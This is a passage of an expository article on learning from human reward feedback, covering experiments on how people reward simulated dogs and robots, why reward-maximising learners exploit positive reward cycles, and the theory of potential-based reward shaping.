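The trainers in that experiment taught an agent with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to one that looked further ahead. So in the second experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot that used its assigned discount factor during training. The robot moved through a 30-cell maze whose shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. It recalculated its plan about forty times per move, which kept its behaviour close to the best possible for the feedback it had received so far. A bad result would therefore suggest a problem with the objective rather than a slow algorithm.

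Performance fell steadily as γ rose. Significantly fewer trainers got the robot to the goal all five times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The difference between 0.7 and 0 was not significant, but each group had only seven to ten people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Knox and Stone later found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 feedback models, including half of those from trainers who had punished more than they rewarded. Some trainers evidently noticed that something was wrong. One, whose robot had γ = 0.9, wrote that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

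The results fit the explanation well, though Knox and Stone call it speculative. They watched five of the mountain-car agents at γ = 1, and all five were moving in circuits.

The 2014 article describes another remedy besides heavy discounting. The researchers changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the robot straight back to the start and its rewards kept accumulating. Robots that planned well then generally did well at every discount factor they tried below 1. As far as they knew, the result with γ = 0.99 was the first time an agent had successfully learned from a human trainer's rewards while giving substantial weight to future rewards.

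Fido's yard shows why this can work. The house was unattractive before because entering it ended his rewards. Suppose instead that his owner carries him back to A whenever he enters the house, and the walk continues. If he gets feedback on every move, the path now earns him +1 on each step forever. At γ = 0.9 that is worth 10, the most any route can bring, while the loop through the flowers from D is still worth only 4.18.

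The agent still has to find this out. Knox and Stone also tested robots that mostly updated their estimates for cells close to where they were standing, as many ordinary algorithms do. These robots did worse even when the task never ended, apparently because the trainers favored reward over punishment.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

TAMER avoids loops by ignoring the future, but it still treats feedback as a number to predict. Another approach, closer to the Bayesian learner, treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. Griffith and colleagues called this *policy shaping* in 2013 and combined it with ordinary reinforcement learning. A person's feedback changes the agent's belief about what to do but does not become part of the reward, so the agent cannot collect it by repeating a loop of actions.

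Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to silence. Many trainers reward right moves and ignore wrong ones. For an agent with such a trainer, no response is bad news. Their algorithm, SABL, assumes that the trainer misjudges a move with probability ε. She then stays silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks the move was right and μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. So

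P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If a trainer always rewards moves she thinks are right and never punishes, μ₊ is 0 and μ₋ is 1. With ε = 0.2, silence is then four times as likely after a wrong move as after a right one. Learning from silence would not help Fido when his owner gives feedback only at the house and the flowerbeds, since she is silent whether he walks up the path or down it.

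Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat could come from twelve places and the dog could run in four directions. SABL learned the right response to all twelve in 53 per cent of sessions. Two learners that averaged feedback as a numerical reward, one modelled on TAMER, did so in 17 and 19 per cent. In a second study, I-SABL, a version that also inferred the trainer's habits, reached 50 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for SABL. SABL's score differed by 30 points between the two studies, which used different groups of people, so only comparisons within a study mean much. Many participants also gave up, and in the first study 71 of 126 finished training at least one dog.

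This experiment provides no evidence about positive reward cycles. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so no learner could have gained from a loop. SABL's lead must come from how it handled mistakes, silence and repeated key presses.

These methods belong mostly to the period from 2009 to 2014, when a typical study had one person at a keyboard teaching one small program. Developers who train language models on human feedback now more often have people compare complete answers and fit a reward model to their choices. Like TAMER, this uses a learned model of human judgement, but the language model is then trained to maximise the reward model's score. If the score is for a complete answer, the answer is in effect a single action, and calling the score a reward or a verdict makes no difference. The distinction matters when each step of the answer has its own score.

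### What each learner needs from its teacher

A maximiser that keeps learning needs its rewards to continue. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Maria, a toddler trying to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then has to leave, and Maria keeps trying until she succeeds. If she had only been collecting encouragement, she should have lost interest once it stopped. Similarly, suppose Fido has γ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and his owner stops giving biscuits. After he repeats a move ten times without a biscuit, the value he assigns to it falls from 1 to 0.35. A mark of zero changes nothing for the Bayesian learner, so he keeps doing what he was taught. A designer can prevent this decline by switching off learning at the end of training, but then the agent can't adapt to anything else.

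The action-feedback learner needs a teacher who knows the right move in every state that matters. Knox and Stone say that the trainer of an agent with γ = 0 has to micromanage it. In their maze, she may have to indicate the right move in each of the 19 cells along the route, unless the agent can generalise from one cell to another. A maximiser with a map of the maze needs only a reward at the goal, though without the map it would first have to reach the goal by chance.

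The teacher's knowledge also limits how good an action-feedback learner can become. Suppose somebody leaves a side door open at B, one step from the house. A maximiser whose owner marks only the house and the flowerbeds gets 1 by going through the side door and 0.81 by taking the path, so he uses the door once he has found it. The action-feedback dog has a reward for going up from B and no mark for the door, so he will walk past it until his owner notices it. But the maximiser finds the side door by the same kind of search that led him to the flowerbed loop, and only the owner's rewards make the first discovery welcome and the second unwelcome.

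Knox and Stone expected agents with a high γ to learn where the goal is, not merely which moves lead to it, and so to cope better when their surroundings changed. Two further tests with feedback from the never-ending maze supported this. In Fido's yard, for example, a wheelbarrow might block C. The action-feedback dog gets as far as B but can't tell which of his two remaining moves is better, because both have a mark of −1. The maximiser can work out a way round through E and D.

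He may not take it, though. At γ = 0.9, he loses 1 immediately by crossing the flowers, and the house reward of 1 is discounted to 0.81 because it comes later. He loses nothing by pacing between A and B, so he stays outside. If the house reward were 2, he would cross the flowerbed and go in. The owner of a maximiser therefore has to decide how much getting home matters compared with a trampled flower, and set her rewards accordingly. The owner of an action-feedback dog that follows the 2015 rule doesn't have to make this comparison, because the dog looks only at which move on each tile has the highest mark.

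## How people reward and punish when they teach

Positive reward cycles mislead a dog that maximises reward, but not one that treats each reward or punishment as a judgement of its action. Cycles in people's feedback are therefore a clue to which kind of learner they expect. Ho and colleagues looked for such cycles in seven experiments, the first two of which (1a and 2a) they had already published in 2015.

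Two hypotheses could explain how people reward and punish when they teach. If people use feedback as *reinforcement*, they are setting up incentives, so they should avoid positive reward cycles and remove any that a pupil starts to exploit. If people use feedback as *communication*, they are telling the pupil which actions are right, and have no reason to avoid these cycles.

The proof that fixed rewards and punishments containing a positive cycle prevent a reward-maximising learner from learning the target policy applies only when the cycle is worth more to the learner than following that policy. A cycle with a small positive total may not draw the learner away. The proof also does not cover a teacher who starts with generous rewards and reduces them later.

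The proof does not establish the hypothesis. The engineers who rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal knew they were training a reward maximiser, and they still created a cycle. A cycle in a teacher's feedback might be the same kind of oversight. To rule this out, we need to know whether teachers realise that their feedback rewards going in circles, and whether they change it when they see a pupil doing so.

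### Marking one move at a time

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave feedback on all 24 possible moves on the nine-tile grid. They used a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1). The moves appeared in random order, each made by a dog of a different colour, so that participants would not treat them as one dog's history.

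Afterwards, the participants said whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to no feedback. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Ho and colleagues used these answers to decide who had knowingly produced a cycle. A loop through the garden counted only if the person's answers implied that a dog would prefer the marks along it to no feedback. A walk back and forth between two path tiles counted only if both marks were above zero. By this test, 36 of the 39 had knowingly produced at least one cycle. The test requires no assumptions about the dog's discount factor or the relative value of scoldings and biscuits.

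The researchers had also chosen one loop in advance, from A up the path to D, down through the garden tiles E and F1, and back to A. A teacher who gave +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one would give a net +2 for these six steps. The participants gave a net +1.20 on average. At γ = 0.99, a loop with that net reward is worth roughly 20 if the dog repeats it forever, while the four steps home are worth at most 4.

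The most telling result comes from a third analysis, which is closest to the definition in the proof. The researchers used each person's marks to work out what a maximiser with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would do. In 38 of 39 cases, it would go round in a loop, and the result was similar for a range of other discount factors.

The teachers in Experiment 1a gave marks that averaged −0.03, so they punished about as much as they rewarded. Their positive reward cycles came from where they put the rewards, not from a general bias towards rewarding. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) had found such a bias when 18 people trained a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. On average, 69.8 per cent of a trainer's rewards were positive, and most trainers favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing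 badly.

### Two ways of marking the path

Ho and colleagues then grouped the participants by how similar their marks were. Two large groups emerged, with 15 and 16 people, and the other eight fell into several small ones. (In 2015, with a different measure of similarity, Ho and colleagues got two groups of 17 and one of five, so the boundaries are not exact.)

The first large group rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. The second group rewarded any step onto a path tile, including steps away from the house, and punished any step onto a garden tile, which neither hypothesis had predicted. The researchers call this *state training* because the feedback depends on the kind of tile the dog arrives at. Most people in the second group had understood the task. When asked beforehand what they were supposed to teach, 11 of the 16 had mentioned going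 to the house.

State training is even worse for a maximiser than marks for right and wrong moves, since the dog can collect a reward on every step by pacing up and down the path. It also works poorly for an action-feedback learner. If every step onto the path or into the house earns the same mark, the dog on B, C or D has two equally good moves, one forward and one back. If he breaks these ties at random each time, he takes 16 moves on average to get home. If he settles each tie once and sticks to it, he has a one in eight chance of ever arriving.

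Experiment 1a is much better evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis than for the action-feedback model. Nearly everyone gave marks that would fail to train a far-sighted maximiser, but fewer than half gave the marks that an action-feedback learner needs. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, with more to follow. They may also have assumed that the dog could already tell path from garden and would generalise from one tile to the next. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because each dog disappeared after one move.

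Another worry is that the slider mixed biscuits and shocks with praise and scolding, so people may have meant the words as messages and the biscuits as incentives. In Experiment 1b, 40 people used a scale with only physical consequences (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used one with only words (harsh scold, scold, praise, strong praise). In the first group 36 people knowingly produced a cycle, compared with 35 in the second, and the marks the two groups gave did not differ detectably.

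The researchers conclude that people use treats in the same way as praise. The participants may instead have paid little attention to the labels and treated both sliders as a scale from bad to good, which would encourage them to pass judgment.

### A dog that improves whatever the teacher does

A teacher who starts with generous rewards can still end up with a sound set of incentives if she cuts the rewards as the dog learns. Experiment 2a tested whether people do this. It had 37 participants, who each trained one dog over eight "days" of up to six steps. They believed that their bonus depended on how well the dog would later do alone, but the researchers had fixed all its moves in advance. The dog wandered at first, improved over the first five days and walked straight home on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop through the garden. None of the teachers rated the dog as completely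 unresponsive to their feedback.

Experiment 2b repeated this with 41 people and lengthened the run of good behaviour before the loop to seven perfect days. The table compares the rewards the teachers gave for the loop.

| Experiment | Perfect days before the loop | Average net reward for the loop | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | none (isolated moves) | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
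| 2a | 2 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| 2b | 7 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

The rewards clearly fade, and after seven perfect days the average for the loop is no longer distinguishable from zero. This result most favours the reinforcement hypothesis, because a teacher removing a cycle would also cut her rewards. Ho and colleagues themselves wrote in 2015 that some teachers seemed to be trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

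Ho and colleagues replied in 2019 that the teachers reduced the reward slowly and never finished. A teacher who wanted to break the cycle could have cut the reward sharply at once. Instead, the teachers in Experiment 2b lowered the reward for a correct step on the path by about 0.05 a day, and it was still around 0.43 on day 12. At that pace, it would have reached zero about nine days later. Ho and colleagues also point out that they tested only one loop, and that others may still have yielded a net positive reward.

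A rough calculation suggests that the shorter loop, from D through E and B, would have brought more net reward than the six-step loop. The six-step loop has four moves that deserve a reward and two that deserve punishment. If each of the four earned 0.43 and the total was 0.19, the two punishments must have averaged about −0.77. The shorter loop has three rewarded moves and one punished one, so at the same values it would bring about +0.5. This assumes that stepping out of the garden earned as much as a step along the path, which the researchers do not report, but a dog looking for the best loop would have tried the short one first.

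The averages also don't show how teachers differed. In Experiment 2a, 24 of the 37 teachers gave a net reward for the loop on the last day, and the other 13 did not.

The teachers evidently knew how well the dog was doing, since their daily ratings of his ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true figure in Experiment 2a. The fading might therefore have been a response to his competence. This would fit the finding, repeated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that trainers tend to reward improvement on what the learner can already do.

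Sophie's trainers gave more rewards per action as training went on, at least over the first three quarters, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to fall as the novelty wore off. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. This is compatible with Ho and colleagues' apparently opposite result, because Thomaz and colleagues counted how often people rewarded a robot that was still learning, while Ho and colleagues measured how much reward people gave a dog that had nothing left to learn.

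### Pupils that learn from the feedback

In the last three experiments, the pupils learned from what their teachers did. Each experiment had 180 participants, 30 for each of six learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward. Two of these were *model-free*, learning the value of each move by trial and error, and two were *model-based*, planning ahead using a map of the grid. In each pair, one algorithm started with neutral expectations and the other with optimistic ones, which made it more likely to try moves it had not yet made.

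The remaining two were Bayesian action-feedback learners. One started with equal probability on all 2,592 policies. The other was limited to the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1, which is roughly how a state trainer seems to think.

Training lasted ten days, with at most ten steps per day, and the teachers pressed one of five buttons after every step. In Experiment 3a, the dog followed what he had learned 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tried something else. In 3b, he always followed what he had learned. In 3c, the pupil was Alex, a four-year-old with muddy feet. He had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet, and the teachers could use the buttons only to praise or scold him.

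The researchers first ran 1,000 simulated teachers for each algorithm, using one of two fixed ways of marking, to check whether a maximiser could be trained in ten days. If it couldn't, failure to train one would mean little.

| Move | Incentive teacher | Signalling teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Forward along the path | nothing | moderate reward |
| From the path into the house | large reward | large reward |
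| Back along the path | moderate punishment | moderate punishment |
| Into the garden | moderate punishment | moderate punishment |
| Out of the garden onto the path | nothing | moderate reward |

The incentive teacher successfully taught all six learners. A maximiser can gain reward only by entering the house, so it has no loop to exploit. An action-feedback learner gets enough information because every wrong move on the path brings a punishment. The signalling teacher was effective mainly with the two action-feedback learners. A person who didn't know which type of learner she had would therefore have done best to reward and punish as the incentive teacher did.

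People did not do this. By the last four days, pupils of all kinds had learned to stay on the path, and in 3a and 3c the researchers detected no difference between the six algorithms in this respect. But only the action-feedback learners reliably went on to reach home. The maximisers tended to walk up to the doorstep and turn back, as Fido did when his owner judged every move. Ho and colleagues counted a day as successful if the pupil got home in fewer than seven steps, which on this grid means four or six. Successful days were significantly more common with action-feedback learners in all three experiments.

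Among the maximisers, the stronger learners were mostly harder to teach. In 3a and 3b, people had less success with the model-based dogs than with the model-free ones, and less with the optimistic dogs than with the neutral ones. The weaker learners were more likely to get stuck in a habit that happened to be right. The pattern was less consistent with Alex. Over the ten days, the model-based version improved faster than the model-free one, and the neutral version improved faster than the optimistic one.

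Participants in these experiments could watch their pupil exploit them, but didn't cut the rewards in response. Rewards for steps along the path fell slightly over the ten days, by 0.01 to 0.03 a day, but no faster for maximisers than for the rest. In 3a, teachers gave the model-based dogs slightly larger rewards than the model-free ones. In 3b, they gave maximisers larger rewards for the steps closest to the house. An owner whose dog keeps turning round at the doorstep may well praise it more warmly for getting that far, which makes turning round even more rewarding.

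This is some evidence of what the teachers intended, since they saw their pupil going in circles and carried on, unlike the bicycle's designers. But it does not show that they understood the problem and chose to communicate anyway. Each of them saw at most 100 moves, and some may never have worked out why the dog would not go in. The reason matters little to anyone building a system for the public to train, who can't count on users to find and remove a cycle.

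Of the two action-feedback learners, people did better with the one that considered every policy. The other began by assuming that tiles are good or bad in themselves, so it took rewards on the path as a sign that the path was a good place to be. The teacher then had to correct that mistake.

### Verdicts, or bribes for a short-sighted dog

The main rival explanation is that people do mean their rewards as incentives, but for a learner who hardly looks ahead. A maximiser with γ = 0 needs exactly the same rewards as an action-feedback learner, so we can't tell from the presence of positive reward cycles which of the two people assume they are teaching. The cycles show only that people don't assume a far-sighted maximiser.

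People's answers to the questions about dogs' preferences in Experiment 1a count against this explanation. If a dog receives one scolding or one praise per move, he must have a γ above about 0.79 to accept two scoldings followed by four praises, and 35 of 39 people thought he would accept. Ho and colleagues made this argument in 2015. However, people could think a dog would like a package of scoldings and praise without expecting him to plan a route through the flowerbeds to get it.

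Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, varied the discount factor. They first proved that, for the Q-learners they considered, the discount factor and learning rate don't affect how fast a teacher can teach if she knows exactly how the learner learns. So if people teach some of these learners more successfully than others, it is probably because those learners are closer to what people expect.

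In one experiment, 791 people trained dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to walk towards the door from every tile, but it started next to the door and would never visit the other tiles if it went straight there. The best teacher first drives the dog away from the door, by punishing right moves or rewarding wrong ones, and then reverses the lesson once the dog reaches the far end. This takes 11 steps on average. A teacher who only rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones would have to wait for the dog to wander away from the door by itself.

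People taught this fairly well when the dog discounted the future heavily and learned quickly, though not as well as the best teacher. Seeing how each possible mark would change the dog's estimates helped them only a little. The results agree with Knox and Stone's maze experiment, where fewer trainers succeeded at high discount factors. They don't show whether people mean their marks as judgments or as incentives, because a learner that discounts the future heavily should be easier to teach in either case.

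Sophie is another maximiser that people could teach. Only one of the 18 trainers failed, although a software error cut short four sessions. The agent was an ordinary Q-learner with γ = 0.75, which is low enough to make many loops unattractive.

Sophie's trainers could also attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had not done anything with it yet, so Thomaz and colleagues conclude that these people were telling her what to pick up next, which fits neither of the earlier accounts of feedback. The algorithm treated these clicks as rewards for whatever she had just done. The trainers were not novices, and rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average.

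*Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) provides more evidence that feedback carries a message. Sarin and Cushman asked 243 people to guide a learner to one target among 64 objects, which differed in six features such as shape and colour. People could give feedback only on a five-point scale from very bad (−2) to very good (2). The learner was a fixed script that made the same choices for everybody for three rounds, and by the third its choice had the right shape and colour.

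In the fourth round, the script always chose an object with two correct features, but which two depended on the version. If it kept the correct shape, which it had now chosen three times in a row, the average mark was −0.27. If it kept only the colour, the mark was −0.93. If it dropped both and chose two new correct features, the mark was −1.32. All three choices were equally close to the target and earned the same number of points.

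A teacher who rewarded only closeness to the target would have given all of these choices the same mark. These teachers apparently wanted the learner to keep what the two had already established. However, shape and colour may also be easier to notice than the other features, and the researchers did not vary which features came first. Each round was a separate choice with no route to plan, so the study provides no evidence about reward cycles. It does show that a teacher's mark can depend on what the learner did earlier and seems to believe, which neither a fixed reward function nor a judgment of the latest choice alone allows for.

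### Real dogs and children

All the pupils in these experiments were programs, and participants in the child version knew that Alex was a program. The seven experiments also used a single small grid and people recruited online for a short task. The cycles are probably not specific to the grid, because Knox and Stone also found them in most people's feedback in a larger maze. It is less certain how people would teach a pupil they live with.

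Ho and colleagues argue that dogs and children are good at maximising rewards, yet people still teach them successfully. They think it is more likely that the pupils treat feedback as a message than that people are hopeless teachers. They mention research in which dogs, but not wolves, responded to communicative signals such as eye contact.

A real dog may also go into the house because he is short-sighted, full after ten biscuits, or tired of walking up and down. None of these reasons requires him to understand anything about his owner's intentions.

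The evidence is better for human pupils. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how people react to praise. Learners who thought the teacher did not know their ability took praise as good news and criticism as bad. The pattern reversed when they thought the teacher did know it, presumably because praise for an easy success suggests that the teacher expected little. If the learners had simply been trying to collect praise, they would have welcomed it in both cases.

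The researchers also do not think that the two hypotheses always exclude each other. For example, using a biscuit to tell a dog it did something right may depend on the dog liking biscuits. They leave open whether parents create positive reward cycles at home, and whether children learn to exploit them.

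## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the best policies unchanged

People who reward a learner for good moves tend to create positive reward cycles, and they seldom remove them. It would help to have a kind of extra reward that cannot lead a reward maximiser astray, whatever numbers the designer picks. Ng, Harada and Russell described one in 1999. The designer rates states instead of moves. She gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually a guess at how good the state is. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is then

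F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. A move to a better state earns a reward, and the move back costs about as much. The action a has no effect on F, so it makes no difference how the agent got from s to s′.

In Fido's yard, a tile's potential could be how many steps closer it is to the house than the start is. The house would then have a potential of 4, but a state that ends the task needs a potential of 0.

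| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | C: 2 | D: 3 | House: 0 |
| Centre | B: 1 | E: 2 | garden: 3 |
| Bottom | A: 0 | F1: 1 | garden: 2 |

At γ = 0.9, Fido gets 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for going from A to B, then 0.8 for B to C and 0.7 for C to D. If he turns round at D, he loses 1.2 going back to C and 1.1 going on to B. Entering the house has a shaping reward of −3, so even with the owner's +1, Fido loses 2 points by coming home. He should still go in, because his other moves from D are worth even less once later rewards are counted.

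### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose that the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its first three shaping rewards, each with its discount, are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Adding them up, γΦ(s₁) cancels between the first line and the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) between the second and the third. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum are left:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

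If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The total shaping reward is therefore −Φ(s₀) wherever the agent goes, and the agent doesn't choose the starting state s₀.

Since this is true of every path, it is also true on average when chance plays a part. So for every policy π, with a dash for values that include the shaping reward,

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

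Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

The same holds for the best values, so Q′∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. The table shows this at the doorstep, with the simpler task rewards of +1 for the house, −1 for each garden tile and 0 otherwise.

| Move from D | Q∗ without shaping | Q∗ with shaping |
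|---|---|---|
| Right, into the house | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| Left, back to C | 0.81 | −2.19 |
| Down, into the flowers | −0.19 | −3.19 |

Klassen adds that the equations hold for any policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too. If a policy falls 0.1 short of the best possible return on the shaped task, it also falls 0.1 short on the original task. This matters in practice because few learners reach the exact optimum.

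Klassen's slides prove the result one step at a time, without adding up an endless series. The best values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of an action to the values available one step later:

Q∗(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

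The first three terms in the brackets are R + F, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and Q∗ − Φ solves it. For γ below 1, Q′∗ is the only bounded solution of that equation, so Q′∗ = Q∗ − Φ.

Both arguments need the potentials to stay within some fixed limit, as they always do with nine tiles or any other finite number of states. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show how the arguments can fail otherwise, using an endless road that runs in both directions from 0 and allows only steps away from 0. Suppose an owner gives her dog 1 for every step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. At γ = 0.9, she can write these rewards in the required form by giving the starting point and everything to its left a potential of 0, and the places to the right potentials of 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on. But the dog now prefers going right, because the potentials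 there grow so fast that γ^T Φ(s_T) climbs towards 10 instead of shrinking to 0.

### What a loop earns

If the agent goes round a loop of n steps and comes back to s, the sum of its discounted shaping rewards is

γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) = (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

Starting from B, the four steps of the loop through the flowerbed earn shaping rewards of 0.8, 0.7, −1.2 and −1.1. With discounting, they add up to 0.8 + 0.63 − 0.972 − 0.802, or about −0.344, which is (0.9⁴ − 1) × 1. If Fido goes round for ever, the discounted shaping rewards total −1, the same as for walking home from B.

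When γ is below 1, potential-based shaping gives a net reward of exactly zero only for loops that start from a state with a potential of 0, though it is often said to do so for any loop. Wiewiora claims, more carefully, that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping, which is correct as long as no potential is negative. But designers often use negative potentials. Suppose the owner subtracts 4 from the potential of every tile except the house, so that each tile's potential is minus its distance from the house. B now has a potential of −3, and one lap through the flowers from B earns a net shaping reward of about 1.03.

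By the usual definition, these shaping rewards contain a positive reward cycle, but it does no harm. Looping forever from B earns 3 in total, the same as walking straight home, so a reward-maximising dog has no reason to prefer the loop. A designer who checks F for loops with a positive sum may therefore reject a safe potential. She should instead check whether every way of continuing from a state earns the same total.

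### Height on a walk

The simplest case is γ = 1, where F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and every loop earns exactly zero. The potential is like height above sea level. If a walker counts metres climbed as gains and metres descended as losses, her total is always the difference in height between the start and the finish, whatever the route. If she counts only the climbs, which is the mistake the simulated bicycle's designers made, she can reach any total she likes by going up and down the same hill.

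In the row of four positions, a bonus of 3 for each step forward had made pacing back and forth worthwhile. Klassen fixes this by giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore earns a total of −2, the same as without the bonus. The goal also has a potential of 9, so its reward stays at 100.

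Conversely, if F adds up to zero around every loop and the agent can get from any state to any other, then F for each step is a difference in height. Let one state have height zero, and let the height of s be the total of F along any route from that state to s. All routes to s give the same total, because adding the same way back to each makes a loop that adds up to zero. A step from s to s′ extends a route to s into a route to s′, so F for that step is the height of s′ minus the height of s.

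A 2024 lecture at Brown University introduced potential-based shaping by requiring the shaping reward F to sum to zero around every cycle when there is no discounting.

No loop passes through the house, so it needs separate treatment. Fido can enter it from D or from the garden tile below it. If his owner gives him an extra 5 for coming in from the garden and nothing for coming in from D, F still adds up to zero around every loop in the yard. But without discounting, he now does better to walk through two garden tiles and collect the 5. The total of F therefore has to be the same along any two routes between the same two states, including routes that end the task. This property is called *path independence*. With discounting, it applies only to routes with the same number of steps.

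### Any other extra reward fails in some task

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that if F is not a discounted difference of potentials, then adding it changes the best policies for some transition probabilities and some task reward R.

Jenner and colleagues give a proof with weaker assumptions than the original. Suppose F never changes the best policies, whatever the task.

1. Consider a task with no rewards of its own, so that R is always 0. Every policy is optimal there. Since F changes nothing, every policy must also be optimal when F is the only reward.
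2. Suppose that two actions both lead from s to s′, but F is larger for one of them. A policy that takes the other action would not be optimal, which contradicts the first step. So F can depend only on s and s′.
3. Take two endless paths from the same state s, and choose the transitions so that the agent can follow either one without fail. Both must be optimal, so the discounted total of F is the same along both.
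4. Call this common total −Φ(s). A path that begins with a step to s′ earns F(s, a, s′) and then γ times the common total from s′. So −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An F that never changes the best policies must therefore be a difference of potentials. (The third step also requires that the agent has a separate action for each exit it may need from a state.)

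Ng, Harada and Russell assumed that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know something about them. In a gridworld, for example, the designer knows that the agent cannot jump across the grid. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge usually doesn't make more kinds of extra reward safe. Their proof requires only that, whenever an agent might move from s to either of two states, it has different actions that could take it to each. In Fido's yard every move succeeds, so his owner knows the transitions completely, but she still has to use a potential if she doesn't know the task's rewards.

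She has more freedom if she knows the task rewards. Suppose she gives Fido a biscuit worth 0.05 for each of the three steps up the path and nothing for the steps back. No potential produces these rewards. But with the simpler task rewards and γ = 0.9, the best move on every tile stays the same, because pacing between C and D forever is worth only about 0.26 from C, while going home is worth 0.95. If she raises the biscuit to 0.25, he turns back at the doorstep. He also turns back there with the 0.05 biscuits if the house is worth only 0.1.

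The theorem shows that a designer who uses a bonus that is not potential-based has to know something about the task's rewards to be sure the bonus is safe. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. The designer can check this by hand on nine tiles, but if she could do the same in a large task, she would have little need to train an agent.

### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to lift a stone depends on how high it is lifted, not on the path it takes, and physicists call a force with this property *conservative*. Jenner and colleagues develop this analogy into a form of calculus for Markov decision processes. Potentials correspond to heights, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is their *gradient*, and the return along a path is a line integral. They prove that a bounded reward function gives the same return along all infinite paths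 from the same state exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential.

They also define a discounted version of the *curl*, which in physics measures how much a field rotates around a point. Their version compares the discounted rewards along two routes of two steps each that have the same start and end. If the rewards are the gradient of a potential, the difference is always zero. Suppose Fido's owner judges every move in the yard as +1 or −1. The route along the path, B–C–D, then brings 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the route through the flowers, B–E–D, brings −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. These totals differ, so her rewards don't come from a potential.

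When γ is below 1 and the agent can undo every move, an even simpler test is to compare the rewards for going to each neighbouring state and back. With potential-based shaping, the agent earns (γ² − 1)Φ(s) on every such trip from s. Conversely, if for every state s all these trips earn the same amount c(s), then the potential Φ(s) = c(s)/(γ² − 1) produces the rewards. Suppose Fido gets a biscuit worth 1 for each step up the path, and γ = 0.9. Going from C to D and back earns 1, but going from C to B and back earns 0.9 because the biscuit comes on the second step, so no potential can produce these rewards.

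With the potentials 0 to 3, both trips from C earn −0.38. The step into the house is an exception because Fido can't undo it, so the designer has to calculate its reward from D's potential.

### Other harmless changes

Adding a reward is only one way to change a task. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function leave various things computed from it unchanged. They are mainly interested in programs that infer a reward function from human behaviour, since no amount of data can distinguish two reward functions that would produce the same behaviour.

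Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policies. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. If a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, she can add 1 to the reward for success and subtract 4 from the reward for failure.

For one known task, Skalse and colleagues give the complete set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when there is a function Ψ such that

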